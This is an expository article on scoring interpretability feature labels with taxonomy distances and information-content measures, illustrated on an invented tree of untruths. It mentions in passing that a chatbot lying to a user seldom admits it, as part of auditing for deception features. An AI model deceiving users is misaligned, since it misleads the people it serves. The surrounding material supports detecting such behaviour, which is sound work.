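Hierarchical precision and recall compare two sets, one containing the proposed label and its ancestors, the other containing the reference label and its ancestors. Precision is the share of the proposed label's set that is also in the reference label's set, and recall is the share of the reference label's set that is also in the proposed label's set. For "fiction", both sets have three members and share two, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. The sets must include the labels themselves because siblings would otherwise have identical sets, and "fiction" would get a perfect score.

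On a tree, hierarchical F1 is the same as Wu–Palmer similarity. Without the root, $A(x)$ has one member for each link between $x$ and the root, so its size is $\text{dep}(x)$. The concepts that two labels share are the LCA and everything above it, which makes $\text{dep}(\text{LCA})$ of them. Substituting these sizes gives

$$F_H = \frac{2\,|A(p)\cap A(r)|}{|A(p)|+|A(r)|} = \frac{2\,\text{dep}(\text{LCA})}{\text{dep}(p)+\text{dep}(r)} = \text{WP}(p,r)$$

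If the sets include the root, each gains one member and the result is Wu–Palmer with the root at depth 1. The two measures are therefore equivalent for single labels on a tree, and reporting both is redundant.

Researchers still use most of these scores. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports path length (as "tree-induced error"), LCA distance, hierarchical precision, recall and F1, and Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared ancestors by the number of distinct ancestors across both sets. It equals $F_H/(2-F_H)$, so it ranks single labels in the same order as F1, though it scores "fiction" lower, at 0.50.

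### Too broad versus wrong in kind

Precision and recall are more informative apart than together, as the scores on the invented tree show:

| Proposed label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Relation to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie told to the user about a price | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | too narrow |
| intentional untruth | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | too broad |
| fiction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | wrong in kind |
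| untruth | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | too broad |
| honest mistake | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | wrong in kind |
| news report | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong in kind |

If precision is 1 and recall is lower, everything the label implies is right but it leaves something out, so it is an ancestor of the reference. If recall is 1 and precision is lower, the label adds something, so it is a descendant. If both are below 1, the label is on a different branch from the reference and names the wrong kind of thing. This rule holds for any two labels in a tree except the root, whose set is empty and whose precision is therefore undefined.

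F1 discards this distinction when it combines the two numbers. A scorer who wants to keep a single number can give precision more weight by using the more general score

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)P_H R_H}{\beta^2 P_H + R_H}$$

with $\beta$ below 1. "Fiction" gets 0.67 whatever $\beta$ is, because its precision and recall are equal. "Untruth" overtakes it once $\beta$ falls below about 0.58, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it scores 0.71. That ranking seems better for an audit. But it comes entirely from the choice of $\beta$, which the taxonomy can't settle.

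The choice also affects which labels are worth proposing. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) studies which category a classifier should output, given its probabilities, to score best on a particular hierarchical measure. Suppose an explainer assigns "lie told to the user" and "fiction" equal probability of being right. If it picks one, its expected F1 is 0.83, halfway between 1 and 0.67. The broader label, "intentional untruth", is certain to get 0.80, so guessing scores slightly better on F1. With $\beta = 0.5$, guessing still has an expected score of 0.83, but the broader label gets 0.91. A labeling method tuned for F1 could therefore learn to give specific labels that are wrong half the time.

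### When shared ancestors count too much

Kosmopoulos and colleagues object that these sets include ancestors unrelated to the mistake. Suppose someone adds the concept "assertion" to the invented tree, just below "communication" and above both "untruth" and "true statement". Every label below it gains an ancestor, which has the same effect as counting the root. The score for "fiction" rises from 0.67 to 0.75, although the label is no closer in meaning to the reference.

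Extra ancestors can also lower a score if a concept has more than one hypernym, as some do in WordNet. In one example from Kosmopoulos and colleagues, the proposed category is a sibling of the right one. Giving it a second parent lowers its F1 from 0.66 to 0.57, although the shortest path between the two categories doesn't change.

Kosmopoulos and colleagues propose an LCA-based F1 to fix both problems. It ignores everything above the LCA. For "fiction", the two sets become {fiction, intentional untruth} and {lie told to the user, intentional untruth}. Each set has two members and they share one, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Adding "assertion" to the tree would not change this.

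With one proposed label and one reference label on a tree, the fix has a simple consequence. The two sets always share exactly one concept, the LCA, and their sizes add up to the path length plus 2. The score is therefore

$$F_{\text{LCA}} = \frac{2}{d(p,r)+2}$$

This is path length on a different scale. "Fiction" and "untruth" tie again, at 0.50, and even "news report" gets 0.29, because no path is long enough to bring the score to zero. The LCA-based F1 is more useful when an item has several correct categories, one of the main cases Kosmopoulos and colleagues had in mind. It would suit features that respond to several unrelated concepts, but it doesn't help separate vague labels from wrong ones.

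Kosmopoulos and colleagues describe an older variant that collects each label's descendants instead of its ancestors. In the tree as drawn, "lie told to the user" has no descendants, so its set contains only itself. "Intentional untruth" gets an F1 of 0.50, "untruth" 0.33 and "fiction" 0. Kosmopoulos and colleagues count the zero as a drawback, because labels on different branches get no credit for the ancestors they share, but it may be an advantage for an auditor. However, the score for "untruth" now depends on how many concepts are listed under it, and WordNet's coverage is very uneven.

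These differences can affect how methods rank. Kosmopoulos and colleagues also applied the measures to systems from two text classification competitions, and report that the choice of measure changed their ranking. But in the ImageNet competition, the ranking had stayed the same.

### Averaging over many labels

The choice between the measures above hardly matters in many image classification datasets, which helps to explain the ImageNet result. For example, iNaturalist-19, a set of photographs of living things, has 1,010 categories, all at the same depth. If that depth is $H$, a mistake with LCA height $h$ has a path length of $2h$ and a Wu–Palmer similarity of $1-h/H$, so all three measures rank mistakes identically. Researchers have instead disagreed about how to average the measures.

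Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, use two averages of LCA height. Mistake severity is the average over wrong predictions only. Average hierarchical distance covers all predictions, and correct ones count as zero. If we consider only the classifier's top prediction for each image, the two are related by

$$\text{average distance} = \text{error rate} \times \text{mistake severity}$$

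On tieredImageNet-H, a set of 608 ImageNet categories, an ordinary classifier had an error rate of 31.58% and a severity of 6.97, which gives an average distance of 2.20. Error rates across all the methods compared went up to 41.53%, but severity stayed between 6.58 and 6.98, so average distance mostly tracked the error rate. Bertinetto and colleagues point out that this fits the ImageNet organizers' decision to drop their hierarchical measure. But they also found that the severity of the remaining mistakes hardly changed as image classifiers improved over the years, which an average over all predictions can hide.

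Mistake severity has the opposite flaw, because a method can improve its score by making more mistakes. Suppose one labeling method gets 90 of 100 lie features right and calls the other 10 "news report", which has an LCA height of 3. Its severity is 3. A second method makes the same 10 mistakes and also calls 40 of the features the first method got right "fiction", which has a height of 1. Its severity falls to 1.4, a better score, although it does worse on those 40 features and no better on the rest.

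A classifier can make milder mistakes on average while making many more of them. Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, retrained several classifiers on iNaturalist-19. One used a version of a method from Bertinetto and colleagues that spreads part of the training target over related categories. It had the lowest severity (average distance over mistakes only), at 1.82, but was wrong 74.7% of the time. An ordinary classifier had a severity of 2.39 and was wrong 36.4% of the time. The ordinary classifier did better on average distance over all predictions, with 0.87 against 1.36. Garg and colleagues conclude that neither average is adequate alone, and that a method should lower severity without raising the error rate. The same test would suit labeling methods, since it keeps a large number of mild errors from counting as an improvement.

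Severity is also hard to compare between taxonomies, or even between parts of one. In tieredImageNet-H, most categories have no other category within one level, so even the mildest mistake for them has a height of 2 or more. Garg and colleagues say this is why severity is around 7 there and around 2 on iNaturalist-19. Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, report a more extreme case in a three-level tree of 100 aircraft types. For 13 of the types, every other type is at the maximum distance, so every mistake counts as the worst possible. A labeling method could do well or badly because of where its features fall in the taxonomy.

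Sani and Anand propose a replacement, the Hierarchically Ordered Preference Score (HOPS), which compares a classifier's ranking of all categories with the ranking that the tree implies. Unlike average distance over several predictions, HOPS accounts for their order. On one dataset, the best and worst possible orderings of the top 20 predictions both had an average distance of 2.06. But when HOPS is computed on only the top prediction, it is the same as ordinary accuracy. It could grade an explainer that ranks many candidate labels, but it gives no partial credit when the explainer offers only one label.

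### Putting weights on the links

All the measures so far treat every link as equally long. Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, let the scorer give each link a weight, as long as the weights on every path from the root to the bottom add up to 1. One of their scores rewards the links that the two labels share on the way down from the root and penalizes those they don't:

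$$\text{LPP} = \frac{\text{shared weight} - \text{unshared weight} + 2}{3}$$

The weights can reverse a ranking. In the invented tree, suppose the three links from "communication" down to "lie told to the user" have weights of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, and other links at the same levels have the same weights where the sums allow. Then "fiction" gets 0.97 and "untruth" 0.93, because nearly all the credit comes from choosing the right main branch. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the vague label "untruth" gets 0.40 and the wrong label "fiction" only 0.30. But "true statement", the opposite of the correct label, also gets 0.30, because it avoids the heavily weighted links at the bottom.

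Lanus and colleagues found similar side effects when they tested the approach on made-up classifiers. A cautious classifier gave labels that were correct or too broad, while an aggressive one gave labels that were too narrow or siblings of the right one. One version of the score divides by the best score possible for the true label. On this version, the cautious classifier scored higher (0.89 to 0.74) when most of the weight was near the bottom, and the aggressive one scored slightly higher (0.98 to 0.96) when most of the weight was near the root. A second version divides by the best score possible for the predicted label. With most of the weight near the bottom, it gave 0.77 to a classifier designed to be as wrong as possible and 0.62 to the cautious one. Lanus and colleagues leave the choice of weights to the tester and say that methods for choosing them need more work. One option is to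 derive the weights from how common each concept is, as measures based on information content do.

### An early use on neurons

Interpretability researchers have used path length since at least 2017, though not to score labels. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, wanted to measure how consistently a neuron in an image network responds to one kind of thing. They took the 1% of images that activated the neuron most and worked out the share $p_i$ that belonged to each category $i$. Then they calculated

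$$\text{LC} = \sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,e^{-d(i,j)^2/2}$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the path length between two categories in WordNet. (This LC stands for "level and consistency" and has nothing to do with Leacock–Chodorow.)

A neuron whose top images all come from one category scores 1. If the images are split evenly between two sibling categories, which have a path length of 2, the score is 0.57. If the two categories are four links apart, the score is 0.50, almost the same as for two unrelated categories. The exponential gives siblings a little credit and more distant relatives almost none. Dong and colleagues report that the score agrees well with human judgment.

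A high score doesn't mean that the obvious label is right. Dong and colleagues also showed the networks adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes that make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. One neuron responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to various objects that the network had misclassified as birds, but not to actual birds. "Bird head" would be a natural label for that neuron, and no distance in WordNet could reveal that the label fails on those images. Across the networks tested, the neurons with the highest consistency scores were the least likely to respond to what the adversarial images really showed.

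## How does information content change the distance between labels?

In *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (1995), Resnik objected to measuring distance by counting links, because links in real taxonomies don't all represent the same difference in meaning. In WordNet, "rabbit ears" is one link below "television antenna", and "phytoplankton" is one link below "living thing", but the second pair differ far more in meaning. Resnik proposed using how common each concept is instead.

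Measures based on this idea come from research on word meanings and, later, protein functions. Nobody appears to have published a method for scoring language-model feature labels with these measures, so the scores on the invented tree below are only illustrative.

### From probability to information

Let $P(c)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn item falls under concept $c$ or any concept below it. The information content (IC) of $c$ is

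$$\text{IC}(c) = -\log_2 P(c)$$

Base-2 logarithms give information content (IC) in bits, and each halving of a concept's probability adds one bit. Every instance of a concept is also an instance of its hypernym, so IC never increases as you move up the taxonomy. The root has a probability of 1 and an IC of 0.

In the invented tree, "untruth" has an IC of 2 bits, "intentional untruth" 3, "fiction" 4 and "lie told to the user" 6. The link from "intentional untruth" down to "fiction" is therefore 1 bit long, and the link down to "lie told to the user" is 3 bits long. The second link is longer because it narrows the category more. Half of all intentional untruths in the tree are fiction, and one in eight is a lie told to the user.

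Resnik similarity is the IC of the most informative concept that covers both labels, which on a tree is the LCA:

$$\text{Res}(p,r) = \text{IC}(\text{LCA})$$

This works less well for grading labels than for comparing words. Clark and Radivojac (2013) point out in *Information-theoretic evaluation of predicted ontological annotations* that any descendant of the right answer scores as if it were exact, and that a vague answer scores the same as a wrong one that branches off from it. On the lie feature, "lie told to the user about a price" would get the full 6 bits, and "intentional untruth" and "fiction" would both get 3. An exact match can also score lower than a wrong label, since "untruth" gets only 2 bits on an untruth feature, less than "fiction" gets on the lie feature.

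### Counting the differences too

Lin, in *An Information-Theoretic Definition of Similarity* (1998), derived a measure from assumptions about what similarity should be. Let $x$ be the information that two things have in common, and $y$ the information needed to describe both of them fully. Lin assumed that similarity depends only on $x$ and $y$, that identical things score 1, and that things with nothing in common score 0 however different they are. The last and strongest assumption concerns things that can be compared from two independent perspectives. Their overall similarity is the average of the two separate similarities, weighted by the amount of information in each description. Splitting the description into a shared part and a remainder then leaves only one possible formula:

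$$f(x,y) = \frac{x}{y}\,f(x,x) + \frac{y-x}{y}\,f(0,\,y-x) = \frac{x}{y}$$

In a taxonomy, a full description of both items takes $\text{IC}(p)+\text{IC}(r)$ bits. What they share is that each belongs to the LCA, which is worth $\text{IC}(\text{LCA})$ twice. So Lin similarity is

$$\text{Lin}(p,r) = \frac{2\,\text{IC}(\text{LCA})}{\text{IC}(p)+\text{IC}(r)}$$

Jiang and Conrath, in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* (1997), started from the links instead. They defined the length of a link as minus the logarithm of the probability of the child given its parent, which equals the difference between their ICs. Adding up the links on the path between two labels gives

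$$\text{JC}(p,r) = \text{IC}(p)+\text{IC}(r)-2\,\text{IC}(\text{LCA})$$

Jiang and Conrath's full formula can also adjust each link for its depth and the number of children its parent has. Most people use "Jiang–Conrath distance" to mean the simple version without these adjustments. Lin similarity is 1 minus this distance divided by $\text{IC}(p)+\text{IC}(r)$, much as Wu–Palmer similarity is 1 minus path length divided by combined depth.

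The table shows how each measure scores labels for the lie feature. Jiang–Conrath is a distance, so lower is better.

| Proposed label | IC | Resnik | Lin | Jiang–Conrath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie told to the user | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| intentional untruth | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 |
| fiction | 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 4 |
| untruth | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| honest mistake | 3 | 2 | 0.44 | 5 |
| communication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
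| true statement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| news report | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

"Intentional untruth" gets less credit under the information-based distance than under Wu–Palmer, which gave it 0.80. The last link to the reference label adds 3 of that label's 6 bits, so even the label's parent lacks those 3 bits.

The two measures also treat unrelated labels differently. Lin similarity is zero whenever the LCA is the root, so the uninformative label "communication" scores the same as "news report". Jiang–Conrath distance is larger for "news report" because that label is specific and wrong. This seems better for an audit, since an uninformative label is less likely to mislead. But the distance has no upper limit, so a scorer who wants credit between 0 and 1 has to choose how to convert it.

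IC measures only how specific a label is. "Intentional untruth" and "news report" both have an IC of 3 bits, but only the first is true of the lie feature. *Decoding functional proteome information in model organisms using protein language models* (2024) uses IC to compare how detailed different programs' predictions are.

### Lin similarity as a weighted F1

Hierarchical F1 gives every ancestor the same weight. Clark and Radivojac instead weight each concept by what they call information accretion, the information gained by moving to it from its parent. On a tree, these gains add up to the IC of the label itself, because everything in between cancels:

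$$\sum_{c \in A(x)} \big[\text{IC}(c)-\text{IC}(\text{parent of } c)\big] = \text{IC}(x)$$

Here $A(x)$ is again the set containing $x$ and all its ancestors except the root. The concepts that two labels share are the LCA and its ancestors, which add up to $\text{IC}(\text{LCA})$. Weighted precision and recall are therefore

$$P_{\text{IC}} = \frac{\text{IC}(\text{LCA})}{\text{IC}(p)}, \qquad R_{\text{IC}} = \frac{\text{IC}(\text{LCA})}{\text{IC}(r)}$$

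and their harmonic mean, the weighted F1, is exactly Lin similarity. If every child makes up the same share of its parent, all the weights are equal and the score becomes Wu–Palmer, as Lin also noticed. The two can be close in practice. For "hill" and "coast" in WordNet, whose LCA is "geological formation", Lin similarity is 0.59 and Wu–Palmer is 0.6.

When every link counted equally, the label "fiction" had a precision and recall of 0.67 for the lie feature. Weighting links by information raises precision to 0.75 and lowers recall to 0.50. The weighting penalizes the label less for wrongly adding fiction, which is common in the tree, and more for leaving out lies to the user, which are rare.

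### Missing and extra information

Jiang–Conrath distance splits into two parts that are easier to interpret than the total:

$$\text{missing} = \text{IC}(r)-\text{IC}(\text{LCA}), \qquad \text{extra} = \text{IC}(p)-\text{IC}(\text{LCA})$$

Missing information is in the reference label but not in the LCA, and extra information is in the proposed label but not in the LCA. The narrow label in the table has an IC of 8 bits, assuming that a quarter of lies told to the user are about a price.

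| Proposed label | Missing | Extra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| lie told to the user about a price | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| intentional untruth | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| fiction | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| untruth | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| honest mistake | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| news report | 6 | 3 | 9 |

"Fiction" and "untruth" both have a total of 4 bits. "Untruth" leaves out 4 bits but adds nothing false, while "fiction" leaves out 3 bits and adds 1 that is wrong. Reporting the missing and wrong bits separately shows this difference.

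Biologists who predict protein function already report missing and wrong information separately. Their taxonomy is the Gene Ontology, and a protein usually has several terms from it. Clark and Radivojac define "remaining uncertainty" as the total information accretion of the correct terms that a prediction lacks, and "misinformation" as the total information accretion of the wrong terms it includes. They average each over all proteins, optionally giving more weight to proteins whose correct annotation is more informative.

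A prediction program typically attaches a confidence to each term, so both averages depend on the threshold for accepting a term. To rank programs with one number, Clark and Radivojac take the threshold $\tau$ that gives the smallest combined value, which they call the semantic distance:

$$S_k = \min_\tau \big(\text{ru}(\tau)^k + \text{mi}(\tau)^k\big)^{1/k}$$

where ru is remaining uncertainty and mi is misinformation. For one label on a tree, with no threshold to choose, $k=1$ gives Jiang–Conrath distance. Clark and Radivojac prefer $k=2$ because it penalizes predictions that have much more of one kind of error than the other. On the invented tree, this breaks the tie. "Fiction" gets a distance of 3.16 and "untruth" stays at 4, so the vaguer label now looks worse only because its errors are all of one kind.

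Clark and Radivojac's results show that a single score can hide whether a program predicts too much or too little. One of the programs they tested, BLAST, copies terms from proteins with similar sequences. The average protein had 10.9 bits of information about its molecular function. At the threshold that maximized Lin similarity, BLAST's predictions contained 27.9 bits of misinformation on average and left 4.7 bits uncertain. With $S_2$, the best threshold gave 3.9 bits of misinformation and left 8.3 bits uncertain. Jiang–Conrath distance led to the opposite extreme from Lin similarity, where BLAST copied terms only from proteins whose sequences matched perfectly. Clark and Radivojac attribute these extremes to averaging over all pairs of predicted and correct terms. The same problem would arise for a feature that responds to several unrelated concepts, though not for one with a single label.

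The field's main competition, CAFA, uses a semantic distance as one of its two main scores. According to *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations*, this is partly because the distance gives little weight to uninformative terms such as "protein binding". In Clark and Radivojac's data, "protein binding" was the only specific term for 26% of proteins with a known molecular function. Feature labels like "common words" could be similarly uninformative.

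Some independent evidence suggests that weighting by information content (IC) helps. Plyusnin, Holm and Törönen (2019), in *Novel comparison of evaluation metrics for gene ontology classifiers*, replaced a known share of correct annotations with errors and tested whether 37 scores reflected how much correct annotation remained. To do well, scores usually needed either IC weights or separate evaluation of each term. IC-weighted versions of Jaccard similarity were the most consistent. Scores based on semantic similarity did well or badly depending on how they combined pairs of terms, so using IC doesn't by itself make a score reliable.

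### Subtracting what the labels don't share

Amigó and Delgado (2022), in *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification*, propose a score that rewards shared information as well as penalizing the rest. It is called the Information Contrast Model (ICM). For one proposed label and one reference label, with the weights they recommend, it is

$$\text{ICM}(p,r) = 3\,\text{IC}(\text{LCA})-\text{IC}(p)-\text{IC}(r)$$

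This score is Resnik similarity minus Jiang–Conrath distance, which is the shared information minus both the missing and the extra information. For the lie feature, the correct label scores 6, "intentional untruth" 0, "fiction" −1, "untruth" −2, "communication" −6 and "news report" −9.

Amigó and Delgado justify the measure by listing properties that a score might need. Four of them apply when each item has one label:

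- A correct label raises the score.
- A correct label is worth more if the concept is rare.
- A wrong label costs more if the concept is rare.
- When concepts are equally common, a label that shares a deeper ancestor with the reference scores higher.

Wu–Palmer has the first and last properties but doesn't account for rarity. Resnik similarity lacks the third. Amigó and Delgado say Lin, Jiang–Conrath and the ICM have all four, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula for Lin similarity. If the categories form a flat list, Lin similarity is 1 for every correct label and 0 for every wrong one, however rare the labels are.

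They also tested scores for items with several labels, using synthetic data with 700 categories. Each test compared two corrupted copies of the correct answers, one with milder errors than the other. When the milder errors were in more common categories, the ICM always gave the copy with milder errors the better score, while hierarchical F1 did so less than half the time. These tests closely follow the list of properties, so a measure designed to have them should pass.

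A more informative test used 36,264 discharge reports from a Spanish hospital. The task was to assign codes for adverse events, but 84% of the reports had none. One program matched keywords and assigned many wrong codes, while another assigned no codes at all. On a scale where the worst of the five programs tested scores 0 and the best scores 1, the keyword program got 0.83 on hierarchical F1 but only 0.43 on the ICM. The program that assigned no codes got 0.97 and 0.92. The ICM showed much more clearly that the keyword program's guesses were worse than assigning no codes.

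Its scale is awkward, however, because a feature's maximum score is the IC of its reference label. An exact match on "untruth" scores 2, while the near miss "lie told to the user about a price" scores 4 on the lie feature. An average over many features therefore depends heavily on the rare ones, which may be what an auditor wants, but it isn't a fraction of full credit.

### Do people agree with these measures?

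The main evidence for IC comes from ratings of word pairs. In 1991, Miller and Charles asked 38 undergraduates to rate 30 pairs of nouns from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (perfect synonyms). The pairs ranged from "car" and "automobile" to "rooster" and "voyage". Resnik gave the same pairs to ten computer science graduate students and postdocs, whose average ratings correlated at 0.96 with the original ones. On the 28 pairs that Resnik could find in WordNet, the ten raters' individual correlations with the original ratings averaged 0.90, which he treated as the upper limit for any automatic measure.

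Resnik similarity scored 0.79, while path length scored 0.66. A version that used the probability of the shared concept without the logarithm scored only 0.67, so the gain depended on measuring information, not just on counting how often concepts occur.

Resnik's longer article, *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (1999), adds a second test with 100 noun pairs. He drew them at random from frequent nouns in online discussion groups, so most pairs had little in common. The table lists his results beside those of Lin and of Jiang and Conrath, who reused the original pairs.

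| Measure | Resnik, 28 pairs | Resnik, 100 pairs | Lin, 28 pairs | Jiang and Conrath, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 0.66 | 0.41 | – | 0.60 |
| Leacock–Chodorow | – | 0.43 | – | – |
| Wu–Palmer | – | – | 0.80 | – |
| Resnik | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Lin | – | – | 0.83 | – |
| Jiang–Conrath | – | – | – | 0.83 |

The ranking of the top measures is weak evidence. With 28 pairs, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.61 to 0.90. Jiang and Conrath also chose their settings for depth and number of children using the same pairs they tested on. Without those adjustments, their measure had a correlation of 0.81.

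The advantage of information content (IC) over path length also depended on how WordNet's separate noun hierarchies were handled. Resnik first gave words in different hierarchies a path similarity of zero. When he joined the hierarchies under an artificial root, path length's score on the original pairs rose from 0.66 to 0.78, almost level with IC. Leacock–Chodorow did slightly better than IC on those pairs. IC was clearly better only on the 100 random pairs. Resnik explains that path length gives "plant" and "animal" the same distance as "white oak" and "red oak", so it overrates the similarity of many unrelated pairs. A large batch of machine-written labels could be closer to the random pairs if many of the labels are badly wrong.

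Later research is divided. Yang and Yin's own comparison favored plain path length, but they cite three earlier studies in which Jiang–Conrath did better than most alternatives on practical tasks, including choosing the right sense of a word and spotting words used by mistake.

Changing the probabilities can't fix a badly arranged taxonomy. People rated the similarity of "furnace" and "stove" at 3.11 out of 4, but the pair's Lin similarity is only 0.18. Jiang and Conrath found that the most specific WordNet concept that covered both was "artifact". When they left this pair out, their measure's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.83 to 0.87.

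Resnik had a different objection to Lin similarity, which gives every pair of identical things a score of 1. He cited psychological evidence that people judge some identical pairs to be more similar than others. Identical twins, for example, can seem more similar than two copies of a simple shape, perhaps because they share more information. This is a fair point about human judgment, but a score for labels needs a fixed maximum if exact matches are to earn full credit. Someone who wants exact matches on rare concepts to count for more can weight the features when averaging, as Clark and Radivojac do with proteins.

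### Where the probabilities come from

Calculating IC requires a probability for every concept, which can come from at least three sources. The first is general text. Resnik used the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English, and counted each noun toward every concept that covers any of its senses. "Crane" therefore counted as both a bird and a machine. Jiang and Conrath used a smaller collection in which people had marked the intended sense of each word, but only about a quarter of WordNet's noun senses appeared in it.

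The choice of counts can change rankings. With Resnik's counts, "boy" and "lad" were more similar (8.4) than "journey" and "voyage" (6.8). With Jiang and Conrath's counts, the order was reversed, with 9.5 for "boy" and "lad" and 10.4 for "journey" and "voyage". The two studies used different versions of WordNet, but each pair was one link apart in both versions, so the counts are the most likely cause.

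Word counts have a more basic problem for features that track behavior, because how often the word "lie" appears doesn't measure how often lying occurs. A chatbot that lies to a user is unlikely to say so, while a novel may use the word often.

The second source is the data researchers used to probe the feature. It at least covers the same inputs as the activations, but somebody has to mark which concepts each text contains. The result also depends on how the researchers chose the texts. If they deliberately included many lies, lies will look common and so carry little information.

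The third is the taxonomy itself, which requires no text. Yang and Yin trace this approach to Seco and colleagues in 2004, who estimated how specific a concept is from the number of hyponyms below it. A simple version sets a concept's probability to the share of all concepts that are at or below it. "Untruth" covers five of the eight concepts in the tree as drawn, so its probability would be 5/8.

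The table shows the effect on the lie feature. Each cell gives Lin similarity, then Jiang–Conrath distance. Only one probability changes in the second and third columns of scores, to keep the comparison simple.

| Proposed label | Tree as drawn | Lies to the user common (1/16) | Fiction rare (1/1,024) | Hyponym counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intentional untruth | 0.67, 3 | 0.86, 1 | 0.67, 3 | 0.64, 1.6 |
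| fiction | 0.60, 4 | 0.75, 2 | 0.38, 10 | 0.47, 3.2 |
| untruth | 0.50, 4 | 0.67, 2 | 0.50, 4 | 0.37, 2.3 |
| honest mistake | 0.44, 5 | 0.57, 3 | 0.44, 5 | 0.23, 4.6 |
| news report | 0, 9 | 0, 7 | 0, 9 | 0, 6 |

Making lies more common raises the credit for every label on the correct main branch. "Fiction" goes from 0.60 to 0.75, although neither the label nor the feature has changed. Researchers who test for deception with lie-filled transcripts and also estimate probabilities from those transcripts would make near misses look better.

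When fiction is rare, "fiction" falls below "honest mistake" on Lin similarity, and its Jiang–Conrath distance from the reference exceeds that of "news report". This could easily happen with a probing set made of news and technical text.

Hyponym counts avoid both problems, but they give every concept at the bottom of the tree the same IC. A label for a lie told to the user then carries no more information than a label for any piece of fiction. The scores also reflect the taxonomy's uneven coverage. WordNet lists many more concepts under "dog" than under "cat", so "dog" would count as a much vaguer label.

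Probing data seems the most suitable source if the sample resembles the text the model normally handles. Researchers should choose the source before scoring and check whether using a second one changes the ranking.

### Rare concepts, missing counts and several parents

Errors in the probabilities matter most for rare concepts. If a concept appears twice in a sample instead of once, its IC falls by one bit, while one extra occurrence of a concept that appears a thousand times lowers its IC by about a thousandth of a bit. Safety-relevant concepts such as lying to the user may be among the rarest in ordinary text, so their scores would be among the noisiest.

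A concept that never appears has a probability of zero and an infinite IC. If it were the reference label, its Lin similarity to every near miss would be zero. Clark and Radivojac avoid this by adding one to the count of every term. Amigó and Delgado give unseen categories a probability of one divided by the number of items. Under their rule, an unseen label has an IC of 10 bits in a sample of 1,024 texts and 20 bits in a sample of about a million. The larger sample alone adds the same 10 bits to the Jiang–Conrath distance between the unseen label and any seen label on another branch. If a concept and its hyponym are both unseen, they get the same IC, so the distance between them is zero and mistaking one for the other counts as an exact match.

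When concepts have several parents, two labels may have more than one lowest shared ancestor. Resnik's rule uses the one with the highest IC. In practice, Lin similarity takes the highest score from any shared ancestor. Both choices are generous, since one unusual shared parent is enough to make two labels look close.

Ambiguous words also distort similarity scores. Resnik scored each pair of words by the highest similarity between any of their senses, which put "tobacco" closer to "horse" (8.26) than to "alcohol" (7.63) because "horse" is also slang for heroin. A free-text label such as "story" could match the wrong WordNet entry in the same way, so someone should choose the intended sense before scoring.

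Clark and Radivojac keep all the parents and define the information accretion of a concept as minus the logarithm of its probability given that every parent is present. *DeepGOPlus* (2019), a program that predicts protein functions, uses the same quantity but calls it information content. Putting those values into Lin's formula would give the wrong answer. In the invented tree, "fiction" has an IC of 4 bits but an information accretion of 1 bit.

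When a concept has several parents, the accretions no longer add up to its IC. Suppose a concept has two parents directly below the root, each with a probability of 1/8. Both parents apply to 1/32 of texts, and the concept applies to half of those, so its probability is 1/64 and its IC is 6 bits. But the accretions add up to 7 bits, 3 from each parent and 1 from the concept itself. The sum is too high because it treats the parents as independent, when they occur together twice as often as chance would predict. Clark and Radivojac acknowledge this mismatch and say that forcing the two values to agree would make them harder to interpret. In such a taxonomy, Lin similarity is no longer exactly a weighted F1, and missing and extra information measured by accretion need not add up to Jiang–Conrath distance.

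## How can a free-text label be given partial credit?

Path and information measures need two positions in a taxonomy, but explainers write phrases, such as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". A scorer can either place each phrase in a taxonomy or compare the two phrases directly, usually with another language model. Placement takes more work and fails for some labels. Direct comparison always produces a score, but it can be hard to tell why a label got its score.

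### Placing a phrase in a taxonomy

Labels are easy to place when they are all names of objects. Sarvadevabhatla, Venkatraman and Babu (2016), in *'Part'ly first among equals*, took image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and tested them on photographs from 12 broader categories, such as "dog" and "bus". They compared the category names by their Wu–Palmer similarity in WordNet, so this score needed no hand-made mapping between the two sets.

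To score a free-text feature label, the scorer first has to find its head concept, the kind of thing that activates the feature. This is often not the grammatical head. Many labels begin with "references to", "mentions of" or "phrases that indicate", and a program that used the grammatical head would group unrelated labels under "phrase". Searching for familiar words doesn't work either, because "lie detector" contains "lie" but refers to a device.

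Next, the scorer chooses the sense of the word. *Being Negative but Constructively* (2017), which concerns test questions about images, avoids this choice by taking the highest Wu–Palmer score over all pairs of senses. That suited its purpose of discarding wrong answers that might be too close to the right one, but it is too generous for scoring labels, as Resnik's "tobacco" and "horse" showed. It is better to choose the sense using the texts that activate the feature, since they usually make the intended sense clear.

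Labels with modifiers are harder to score because WordNet has an entry for "lie" but not for "lie told to the user". If the scorer drops the modifier, "lie told to a rival" becomes an exact match for "lie told to the user". The scorer can instead add a new concept under "lie", but then has to estimate that concept's probability to calculate its information content. A label with two modifiers, such as "political lie told to the user", also needs two parent concepts.

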